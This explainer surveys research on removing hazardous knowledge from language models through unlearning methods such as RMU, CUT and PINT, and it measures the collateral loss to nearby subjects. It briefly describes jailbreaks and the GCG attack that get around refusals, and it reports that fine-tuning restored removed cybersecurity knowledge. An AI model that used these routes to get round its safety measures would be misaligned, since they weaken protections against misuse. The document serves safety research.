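# What Language Models Lose When Harmful Knowledge or Concepts Are Removed

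## What does it mean to remove knowledge or a concept from a language model?

Unlearning and concept erasure remove things from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge or behaviour. Concept erasure changes the model's internal representations so that nobody can read a given concept, such as gender or toxicity, from them. Unlearning research began largely with privacy law, which lets people demand that companies delete their data. Later safety work aims to remove things like bioweapons expertise, hacking skills and abusive language. Both methods also tend to remove some harmless material. Researchers still disagree about how much is lost and whether the loss is avoidable.

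### Where a model keeps what it has learnt

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer gives each token a new list of numbers, usually thousands of them. These numbers are the activations. Researchers also call them representations because they carry information about the text, such as its language, its subject, and whether its tone is hostile.

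The weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights by training further on much less text. Facts in the weights don't have addresses as rows in a database do, so an engineer cannot look up a recipe for a toxin and delete it. The methods described below are all less direct, which causes much of the trouble with them.

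### Knowledge, concepts and dispositions

Suppose a thief has stolen a small company's customer records and wants money for them. The thief could have a model write the threatening email. The company could have a model check whether an email is a threat, which is not always obvious because a threat like "it would be a shame if your customers heard about this" has no hostile words in it. The owner could also ask a model what the thief will do next if the company pays half.

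Someone who wants to make a language model safer has to decide whether to remove knowledge, the representation of a concept, or a disposition. Knowledge means facts and procedures, such as how a laboratory cultures a pathogen or how extortion gangs collect payment. The representation of a concept is the pattern in the model's activations that separates, for example, threats from other messages or cruelty from kindness. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as cruelly. A good crime novelist can know how cruel people act and recognize cruelty without tending to be cruel.

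The distinction probably matters in practice too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept biology related to bioweapons out of a model's training text, and the model durably lacked that knowledge. Other groups had tried the same with toxic text, but their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity or a readiness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. This explanation fits both sets of results.

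### Four ways to intervene

Refusal training is the most familiar method. Developers fine-tune the model to decline certain requests, such as the thief's request for an email. The model keeps the underlying ability, and users have found many prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusal. A jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks, which was a main reason Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

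Developers can also filter harmful material out of the training data before the model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of suspicious terms and, in their strictest version, dropped every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Li and colleagues had doubted that filtering would be enough, since users can fine-tune the missing knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues later found that this takes far more fine-tuning than undoing the usual fixes applied after training, but their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

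Unlearning starts from a finished model and needs examples to define its target. The forget set is the collection of texts that define what to remove, and the retain set is the collection that defines what to keep. For biology, Li and colleagues took research papers as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then fine-tuned the model to minimise a sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

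The forget term is large when the model's activations on the forget texts are far from the method's target, a state that is scrambled or lacks the knowledge being removed. The retain term grows as the activations on the retain texts move away from those of the original model. The number α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Concept erasure usually edits a model's activations while it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the aim as suppressing information about one concept in a representation while preserving as much of the rest as possible. The best-known technique, from *LEACE* (2023), uses a formula fitted to labelled examples. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that linear classifiers, a simple class of model, cannot detect the concept in the edited activations.

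### The trade-off, and what counts as a loss

A very large α leaves the model almost unchanged, so the target survives, while a very small α removes the target but may also remove much else. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) describes this trade-off using the usual terms forget quality, meaning how thoroughly the forget set is removed, and model utility, meaning how well the model still does everything else. Collateral loss is unintended damage to benign knowledge or skills from a removal method. The material most at risk is adjacent knowledge, which is harmless but close to the target in subject or vocabulary, as introductory virology is to bioweapons.

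The choice of texts matters at least as much as α. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book. The person asking seldom knows which training documents support the behaviour. Obvious ways of collecting the forget set, such as searching for exact matches, often led to weak suppression, and the choice of texts affected what else the model lost. Unlike a song, a threat has no fixed wording, and nobody has a complete list of the texts from which a model learns to threaten people. Many of those texts will be novels, court reports and advice for victims.

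Filtering training data involves the same trade-off. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small models from scratch after removing the documents with the most medical content, up to a fifth of the text. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and only 0.03 on a broad mix of subjects. The filter targeted only medicine, but the model also lost some biology because the two subjects overlap.

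Whether to call that damage is less simple than it looks. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for one strict goal: the edited model should be nearly indistinguishable from a model that developers retrained from scratch without the forget set. In symbols,

$$\text{Dist}\big(P(\Theta'),\, P(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where Θ′ is the edited model, Θ_R the retrained one, P the probability distribution over possible results (training involves chance), Dist some measure of distance and τ the tolerance. On this view the retrained model settles what should be lost. If a model that never saw the forget set would be worse at virology, then the edited model ought to be worse at virology too.

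Safety work mostly lacks an independent standard for what a model should forget. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget how to help with bombs. Somebody must decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry, because the training data doesn't determine the answer. They conclude that most safety "unlearning" is suppression of a capability. That seems right, though the broader use of the word has stuck. Claims of collateral loss in the safety literature therefore always depend on somebody's view of what the model should have kept.

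The phrase "no longer has, or no longer shows" in the definition of unlearning also covers very different outcomes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks these outcomes by level. At the lowest level, the model only stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. At a higher level, traces of the material inside the model fade. At the highest, the model behaves like one that was never trained on the material. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level and calls the highest an open challenge.

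### Can the writing go while the recognising stays?

In principle, a system can lose the ability to deliver threatening emails without losing the ability to spot threats or predict what extortionists will do. A crude way to do this is to add a second program that discards any model output that looks like a threat. The model's weights have not changed, so it does the other two tasks exactly as well as before. This shows that the abilities are logically separable, although filtering the output is not removal in any interesting sense.

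Separating recognition from generation inside the weights is harder, but it may be possible because the two make different demands on the model. A model has to process a threat as input to recognise it, but has to give the threatening words a high probability as output to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued the pretraining of a model with about a billion weights and mixed in Reddit documents with toxic passages. In one version, the training ignored how well the model predicted the toxic words but left those words in the context, so the model still had to use them to predict the harmless words that followed.

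The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could tell toxic from harmless comments from the model's activations. The classifier did better on this model than on one trained on the same documents in the ordinary way, and this model also wrote significantly less toxic text. So a model does not need practice in producing something to recognise it, at least for toxicity in a small model. The experiment separated the two abilities during pretraining, which is easier than separating them after a model has learnt them together, and it did not test prediction.

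Prediction is the harder case. The owner who asks what the extortionist will do next may only want a summary, such as "he will probably publish a sample of the records and ask again". But a language model predicts text, and predicting the extortionist's next email word for word is very close to writing it. A method that makes threatening sentences improbable everywhere will make them improbable in that prediction too. Experiments are needed to test whether it would also make the model worse at judging what the extortionist will do.

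Concept erasure has the opposite problem. A classifier that detects "threat" in the model's activations is recognising threats, so if the erasure works, it removes that way of recognising them. Erasing the concept to stop a model from threatening people therefore risks making it worse at warning them about threats.

### Why remove cruelty at all?

The plainest reason for removal is misuse, since a model that writes convincing threats is useful to people who send them. Another concern is how AI systems themselves would act, particularly in conflicts with other agents. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss this in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. Spite in this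 sense overlaps a good deal with cruelty, though cruelty is about suffering.

Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes destructive conflict more likely. When a fight would ruin both sides, an ordinary agent has reason to settle. A spiteful agent has less reason to, because it counts the other side's ruin as a gain. It may also do harm for its own sake. To reduce spite, they propose changes to training, such as rewarding agents for how well they do rather than for doing better than their rivals. They see one possible downside, that others might offer worse deals to an AI they believe is less spiteful, and they expect it to be small.

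The argument so far is about a model's disposition. It does not require a model that doesn't know what spite is, and such a model could be worse at protecting people. It might read the email about a shame as sympathy, or advise the company to pay because it expects the thief to keep his word. Some evidence points this way. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model with the least exposure to toxic text was the worst basis for recognising it. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had leading models play fictional characters and found that the portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. The models often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. The paper suggests that safety training is the cause, but this is still a hypothesis, and a model that plays a manipulator badly may still be able to recognise one. Still, this is the sort of result one would expect if the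 worry were justified.

### The usual measuring instruments

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), one of three tests used often in this research, is a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version Li and colleagues published has 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000; the public release described in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) has 3,668. Each question offers four answers, so the target score after unlearning is 25%, the score expected from blind guessing. A score of zero would be suspicious, because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it every time.

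The questions do not ask for weapon recipes, since a public list of those would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels:

| Level | Biology | Computer security | What unlearning should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The role of mitochondria in a cell | What ransomware is | Keep it |
| Precursor | Expert virology, reverse genetics | Reverse engineering of software | Remove it; WMDP tests this level |
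| Hazardous | Instructions for making smallpox | Capabilities for attacking power grids | Make it unreachable by removing the precursors |

The scheme works only if a model's scores on the precursor questions reflect its hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score is therefore decent evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions.

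A model can score above the 25% floor without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They made a stricter set of 868 questions by leaving out those that other models could guess from the answers alone.

MMLU measures how much general knowledge a model has kept, using four-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law and history to physics. The subjects include virology and computer security, so MMLU tests some knowledge close to what was removed, but each subject has little effect on the average. If all 57 counted equally, a fall of 40 points in virology would lower the average by 0.7 points. MT-Bench measures whether a model can still follow instructions and hold a conversation over several turns, on a scale from 1 to 10.

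Li and colleagues released WMDP together with an unlearning method now known as RMU. The method brings two models' WMDP scores close to the level of random guessing, while their MMLU averages fall by only a few points. None of the three tests was designed to show whether a model can recognise a veiled threat or work out what an extortionist will do.

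## How does representation misdirection work, and what does it cost nearby subjects?

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a model so that hazardous texts produce useless activations partway through its layers, while other texts produce nearly the same activations as before. Li and colleagues built it to remove knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They did not apply it to chemistry because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. Their models also lost much of what they knew about ordinary virology and computer security.

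### The method step by step

RMU keeps one copy of the model frozen as a reference and trains another. The researchers pick one layer, ℓ, and draw a random vector **u** of length 1, with as many entries as the activations at that layer. They multiply it by a constant c to make a long target vector.

The changing copy then reads a text from the forget set. For each token, RMU measures the squared distance between the activations at layer ℓ and the target. The forget loss is the average of these distances:

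$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here x_f is a forget text with L_f tokens, and M_updated(t) is the changing copy's activations for token t. Lowering this loss pulls the activations for every token of every hazardous text towards one random point. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggested that the method works largely because these activations become unusually large, which makes them hard for later layers to process.

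The researchers draw **u** once and keep it for the whole run. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new random vector at every step would pull the activations in unrelated directions and leave them close to where they started.

The retain loss has the same form, but its target is whatever the frozen copy produces for the same token of a retain text x_r:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

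Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. No single α suits every model, and for the first version of the method Li and colleagues searched values from 1 to 10,000. To remove two subjects, they alternated updates between biology and cybersecurity.

They found it sufficient to compute both losses at layer ℓ and to change the weights of only three layers, ℓ and the two before it. This saves memory. A loss at one layer can also preserve the whole model's behaviour, because the layers after ℓ keep their old weights and depend only on layer ℓ's output. If a text's activations at ℓ have not changed, the model's output on that text has not changed either.

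The model is guaranteed to behave as before only on texts whose activations don't change. A question from a first-year virology exam is in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so the effect on the model's answer depends on whether the three altered layers change the question's activations, as they do for a virology paper, or preserve them, as they do for the retain texts.

### From CUT to RMU

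The 2024 numbers come from two versions of the method, which later work does not always distinguish. Li and colleagues called the first version CUT. They prompted the model to act as a novice in some topic, such as malware analysis, and separately as an expert. They then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones and steered the model's activations on hazardous texts in the resulting direction.

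The revised version, called RMU, replaced this vector with a random one. According to Dang and colleagues, the reasoning was that forgetting may depend less on any particular direction than on making the activations larger. The version of the paper that Li and colleagues published at ICML 2024 also describes RMU.

The subject-by-subject scores below are for CUT. All are percentages except MT-Bench, the conversation test.

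| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
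| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

The revised version gives these results for RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
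| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The untouched models' scores differ a little between the two versions, so small differences between CUT and RMU mean little. Li and colleagues report that RMU, like CUT, greatly lowered scores in the nearby subjects of virology and computer security, while scores in college biology and college computer science held up.

Representation misdirection was still precise by the standards of early 2024. The same researchers tried three older methods on Zephyr. LLMU left the model with 59.5% on WMDP biology and lowered its MT-Bench score to 1.00, the minimum. The model kept most of the hazardous knowledge but could no longer hold a conversation. SCRUB and SSD also removed less hazardous knowledge than representation misdirection and did more damage to the model's general abilities, though their inventors had designed them for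 image classifiers.

Zephyr's college biology score fell from 65.3% to 64.6%, a difference of one question out of the 144 that MMLU has on the subject. Virology fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model lost more in several subjects, including 15 points in college computer science and 38 in computer security. Chemistry, which nobody had tried to remove, fell by about four points in both models.

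Li and colleagues argued that harmful knowledge should be easier to remove cleanly in biology than in cybersecurity, because some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attack, while most cybersecurity knowledge serves attackers and defenders alike. For instance, a model can lose the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming worse at developing countermeasures. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes a perfect removal tool. CUT lowered both models' virology scores to about the level of guessing, while each model kept some of its computer security knowledge.

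### Why an average hides the loss

MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, of which 166 cover virology and 100 cover computer security, so getting 49 fewer virology questions and 13 fewer computer security questions right lowered Zephyr's average by less than half a percentage point. A hospital using the model to explain infections to patients might care only about the virology questions.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on law, economics and physics. They chose these harmless subjects because they seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU, and they built the forget sets from openly licensed textbooks. For each subject, they named a closely related one that the model was supposed to keep. All the scores below are for Zephyr-7B.

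| Subject removed | Version | Removed subject | Relative to be kept | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | CUT | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Law | RMU | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | CUT | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Economics | RMU | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
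| Physics | CUT | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Physics | RMU | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |

The starkest case is jurisprudence, where Zephyr scored 46 points above chance before CUT and 7 points above chance afterwards. This drop barely affects the MMLU average, because MMLU has only 108 jurisprudence questions. The average fell by 7.8 points, mainly for other reasons. One is that it includes the law questions the model was meant to fail, so it combines intended and unintended losses.

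Raw points can also make a loss look smaller than it is. Zephyr started at 34.6% in mathematics, fewer than ten points above guessing, and RMU removed more than half of that margin. The loss on the physics test looks mild partly because Zephyr was already bad at mathematics.

The random vector was not clearly better for nearby subjects than the novice-minus-expert vector. It lowered scores less in jurisprudence and econometrics but more in mathematics. Each comparison used a few hundred questions or fewer, so some of these differences may be noise, though the one in jurisprudence is far too large to be.

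### Why a score at chance does not show that knowledge is gone

On WMDP, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. A model will score about 25% whether it has lost the facts or still has them but cannot make sense of the question.

The second explanation is plausible because RMU changes the weights in only three layers. If some of the knowledge is stored in later layers, it is still there, but those layers no longer receive the input that would retrieve it. Li and colleagues concede that changing so few layers perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

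They offer two pieces of evidence to the contrary. First, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. This rules out a superficial change to an otherwise normal model, such as a learned refusal. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because RMU is designed to scramble the activations after layer ℓ.

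For the second, they used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a prompt, makes a model comply. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but had still failed against the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. The test used only one biology prompt and one security prompt, so it shows that the attack can fail but not how often. Fine-tuning was more successful and brought the cybersecurity score back up in the researchers' own test.

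The unlearned model answered the attacked prompts with gibberish. An honest user, such as a student with a virology question, could tell what had happened from a refusal but not from a string of stray characters.

The same caution applies to the collateral losses. Zephyr's 22.9% score in virology doesn't prove that introductory virology was erased from the model's weights. But users can't get that knowledge by asking, so the difference hardly matters to them.

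### What Wikitext did as the retain set

Part of the damage comes from the choice of texts. The biology forget set consisted of the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing". They had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and kept those rated 9 or higher.

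RMU's developers also collected two retain sets closer in subject to the material being removed, one of general biology papers and the other of passages on topics such as databases, operating systems and web development. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose.

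When Wikitext is the retain set, almost nothing in the training tells the model to keep basic virology. The forget loss changes the model's activations on any text that resembles a virology paper, while the retain loss preserves them on articles about other subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU then has no way to determine exactly what to remove and what to retain. They released the unused retain sets hoping that later methods could make better use of them. The cybersecurity retain set would probably help preserve programming knowledge more than security knowledge, because its search terms include no defensive security.

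Their other remedy is for a company to give the public the unlearned model and give vetted security professionals and virologists the original. That helps the people the company vets but does little for a student, or for the owner of a small firm who has just received an extortion email.

### What RMU collapses, and the alternative called PINT

A better retain set may not be enough, because the forget loss itself asks for more than forgetting. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, show this by splitting it into two parts. Write z₁ to z_m for the activations of m forget tokens and z̄ for their average. Up to a constant factor, the forget loss is then

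$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|z_j - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 = \|\bar{z} - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|z_j - \bar{z}\|_2^2$$

The first part is the distance from the average activation to the random target, and the second is the spread of the activations around their average. Both have to shrink, so RMU moves the activations for all the forget tokens to a single point, whatever the tokens mean. Shkabrii and colleagues call this collapse. In their example, a model should forget that an invented man's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If everything about both parents lands on the same point, the later layers cannot distinguish the parents and have to give the same answer for each.

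To test the consequences, researchers fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on questions about 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They then used RMU to try to remove the occupations of 256 of these people while keeping their majors. Accuracy on the occupations fell close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. Tuning the layers and other settings did not close the gap.

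The retain set in this experiment described the same people as the forget set, so the damage cannot be due to a distant retain set like Wikitext. Collapse is the likely cause. The test is severe, since "What did she major in?" is much closer to "What is her occupation?" than a virology exam is to a weapons protocol. But it isolates the problem, and the result fits the earlier finding that RMU works poorly when the forget and retain sets are alike.

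The method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose instead, PINT, aims at a weaker condition than collapse. To reproduce a text, a model needs activations that carry information about the next token. PINT trains the model to remove this dependence on the forget set. It measures the dependence with a statistic called HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion):

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

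The matrix K holds the similarity between each pair of activations. L holds a 1 for each pair of positions with the same next token and a 0 for every other pair. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is high when positions with the same next token have similar activations. With suitable measures of similarity, the true value of HSIC is zero exactly when the activations and the next tokens are independent. PINT uses the same retain loss as RMU but computes it at the last layer.

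The activations can then still differ, as long as the differences can't be used to predict the next token. In the test with the invented people, PINT kept accuracy on the majors at 97%, while accuracy on the occupations fell to about chance.

PINT also comes with a theorem. Let EM be the share of forget tokens that the model predicts correctly, and EM⊥ the share it would get right if the next tokens were drawn at random from the forget set. Then

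$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_{\perp} \le C_\theta \sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

where C_θ depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change between similar activations. Lowering HSIC therefore lowers the ceiling on memorisation, unless C_θ rises enough to cancel the gain, which never happened in the experiments. The theorem is about predicting the exact words of the forget set. That suits copyright and privacy better than weapons, because people can explain a dangerous procedure in many different words.

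Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks, trying about 2,400 settings in total. They scored each method by how much of the original model's usefulness survived at each degree of forgetting, with 1 as a perfect score. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. But on a benchmark built from BBC news articles, every method, including PINT, removed at least a third of the model's usefulness before the model answered questions about the forgotten articles as badly as a model never trained on them.

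PINT also changes what a user sees. When asked about the invented man's parents, the treated model gave a false answer, that his father was an actor and his mother a professor of literature. A model retrained without the facts also made up answers, so this counts as success under the strict definition of unlearning. In a subject like virology, a fluent wrong answer could be worse than gibberish, because a reader can easily spot gibberish but may well believe the wrong answer.

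### Newer and larger models

RMU's success on the models tested in 2024 does not carry over well to newer ones. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested RMU and Adaptive RMU on four open models with seven or eight billion weights. Adaptive RMU, a variant from 2024, adjusts the constant c to the size of the activations on the forget texts. This makes sense because a target far larger than one model's activations may be an ordinary size for another.

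They designed the third candidate themselves. It replaces squared distance with the angle between vectors, because they thought direction matters more than length, and it learns α during training. To measure forgetting and general ability together, they corrected the WMDP and MMLU results for guessing and multiplied them into a single score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Untouched | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Atil and colleagues' method |
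|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

An untouched model scores almost 0.3 because it does not know every hazardous answer. RMU clearly improved on that score only for Mistral 7B, the model Zephyr is based on, and made almost no improvement on the other three. In practice, a score of zero means that the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. This happened once with Adaptive RMU and once with the new method.

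The choice of settings may explain some of this. Atil and colleagues had limited computing resources, and Shkabrii and colleagues warn that results in this field depend heavily on tuning. Even so, a method that needs a new search for settings for every model, and can ruin the model if that search fails, is less practical than the 2024 tables suggest.

PINT has the best result here for a larger model. Shkabrii and colleagues used it to lower Llama 3 70B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points, from 75.2% to 75.0%. This is impressive, but the MMLU score is again an average, this time hiding how the loss is spread across 57 subjects. If every question counts equally, 0.2 points is about 28 questions, and all 28 could come from the 100 on computer security rather than being scattered harmlessly across subjects.

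### Side effects of the target vector

RMU's random vector has no meaning to the model, which raises the question of what a meaningful one would do. Dang and colleagues tried vectors that stand for concepts. To find one for truthfulness, they trained a simple classifier to separate true from false answers by the model's activations and used the direction it had learnt. They then trained the model to add this vector to its activations on WMDP's hazardous texts, again with Wikitext as the retain set:

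$$\text{target} = \lambda_{\text{ref}} + c\,\lambda_W$$

Here λ_ref is the frozen model's activation and λ_W is the concept vector. This target changes with the text, unlike RMU's, so the activations do not all have to collapse into one point.

Forgetting worked about as well as it did with a random vector. Zephyr's score on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%. It also became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its score on the version that allows several correct answers rose from 55.0% to 62.3%, while a random vector raised it to 55.9%. Mistral 7B improved by a similar amount.

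Removing the truthfulness direction from the activations on hazardous texts instead lowered Zephyr's score on the same test to 40.0%. Training that changed how the models process texts about pathogens and hacking also changed their answers about everyday misconceptions. Holding the activations in place on Wikipedia articles did not prevent this.

A random vector should be safer because, as Dang and colleagues show, a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept. With 4,096 numbers per token, as in Mistral 7B, their formula gives at most about a 1% chance that the overlap exceeds 0.05, where 1 is perfect alignment. Their proof assumes that the vector can point in any direction. Li and colleagues used a vector with only positive numbers, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the original RMU, though there is no obvious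 reason why a concept should line up with such a vector.

CUT uses a concept vector, "novice minus expert", so if the effect holds there too, CUT may have made models somewhat more novice-like in general. Yi-34B lost 3.9 points of MMLU under CUT and 2.0 under RMU, which is consistent with this, but other details also changed between the versions.

A test of sentiment bears more directly on whether a treated model can still recognise hostility. Dang and colleagues pushed the activations on hazardous texts from negative towards positive sentiment, then had the models classify negative passages. Neither model had been trained to forget reviews or complaints, but the share of negative passages that Zephyr recognised fell from 82.5% to 43.9%, and Mistral 7B's share fell from 95.3% to 55.4%. When the treatment used a random vector instead, Zephyr recognised 77.1%.

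## What losses do standard benchmarks miss?

Standard benchmarks often miss the loss of harmless knowledge close to the removed subject, because they ask few questions about it and usually accept a single letter as the answer. They also miss failures that depend on wording. A model that has forgotten the Challenger disaster may fail a geography question about the Challenger Deep, the deepest known part of the ocean. Researchers have found such losses by writing questions to expose them. It is harder to say how common the losses are, since the most alarming figure comes from questions that researchers kept because the model failed on them.

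### The search for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The fourth condition strictly separates collateral loss from intended loss. If a paper in the forget set explains what COVID-19 is, then a question asking for that explanation does not count toward collateral loss, even if it is harmless.

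Ko and colleagues looked for losses in four unlearned models. One was a version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had trained with RMU and released. The other three were copies of Mistral 7B, each trained with a different method to forget 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. Two of these methods, LLMU and GAKL, use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget texts. LLMU also pairs harmful prompts with irrelevant answers, while GAKL keeps the model's output on the retain set close to the original's. The third method, NPOGD, treats harmful answers as the rejected option in a comparison, which makes training more stable. The researchers trained all three models until none gave a harmful answer to any of the 50 prompts.

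They then collected questions about what they call adjacent knowledge. Another language model picked out terms from each forget text and wrote a safe, general question about each one. In the example they gave it, a text about pipe bombs leads to questions about the use of pipes in plumbing and of potassium nitrate in agriculture. This step, which doesn't depend on how an unlearned model behaves, produced 200 questions from the harmful exchanges and 1,000 from 200 biology papers.

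The second search does depend on it. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, to make Llama 2 7B write questions that the unlearned model would fail. For each question q and the unlearned model's response r, a judge model gave a score:

$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

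Here c runs from 0 to 9, with higher values for worse answers. The full reward also included bonuses for questions that differed in wording and meaning, so that the question-writer would not repeat one successful trick. The researchers kept only the questions with a score of 10. They call the knowledge behind these questions latent.

Finally, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed invalid questions and any question that a text in the forget set could help answer. For RMU, this cut the adjacent questions from 1,000 to 105 and the latent questions from 1,627 to 359. Removing near-duplicates then left 75 latent questions. For the other methods, 161 adjacent questions and 300 or 350 latent ones remained.

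The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. In the table, "lowest" is the share of the unlearned model's answers that scored 1.

| Method | Adjacent | Lowest | Latent | Lowest | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.88 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
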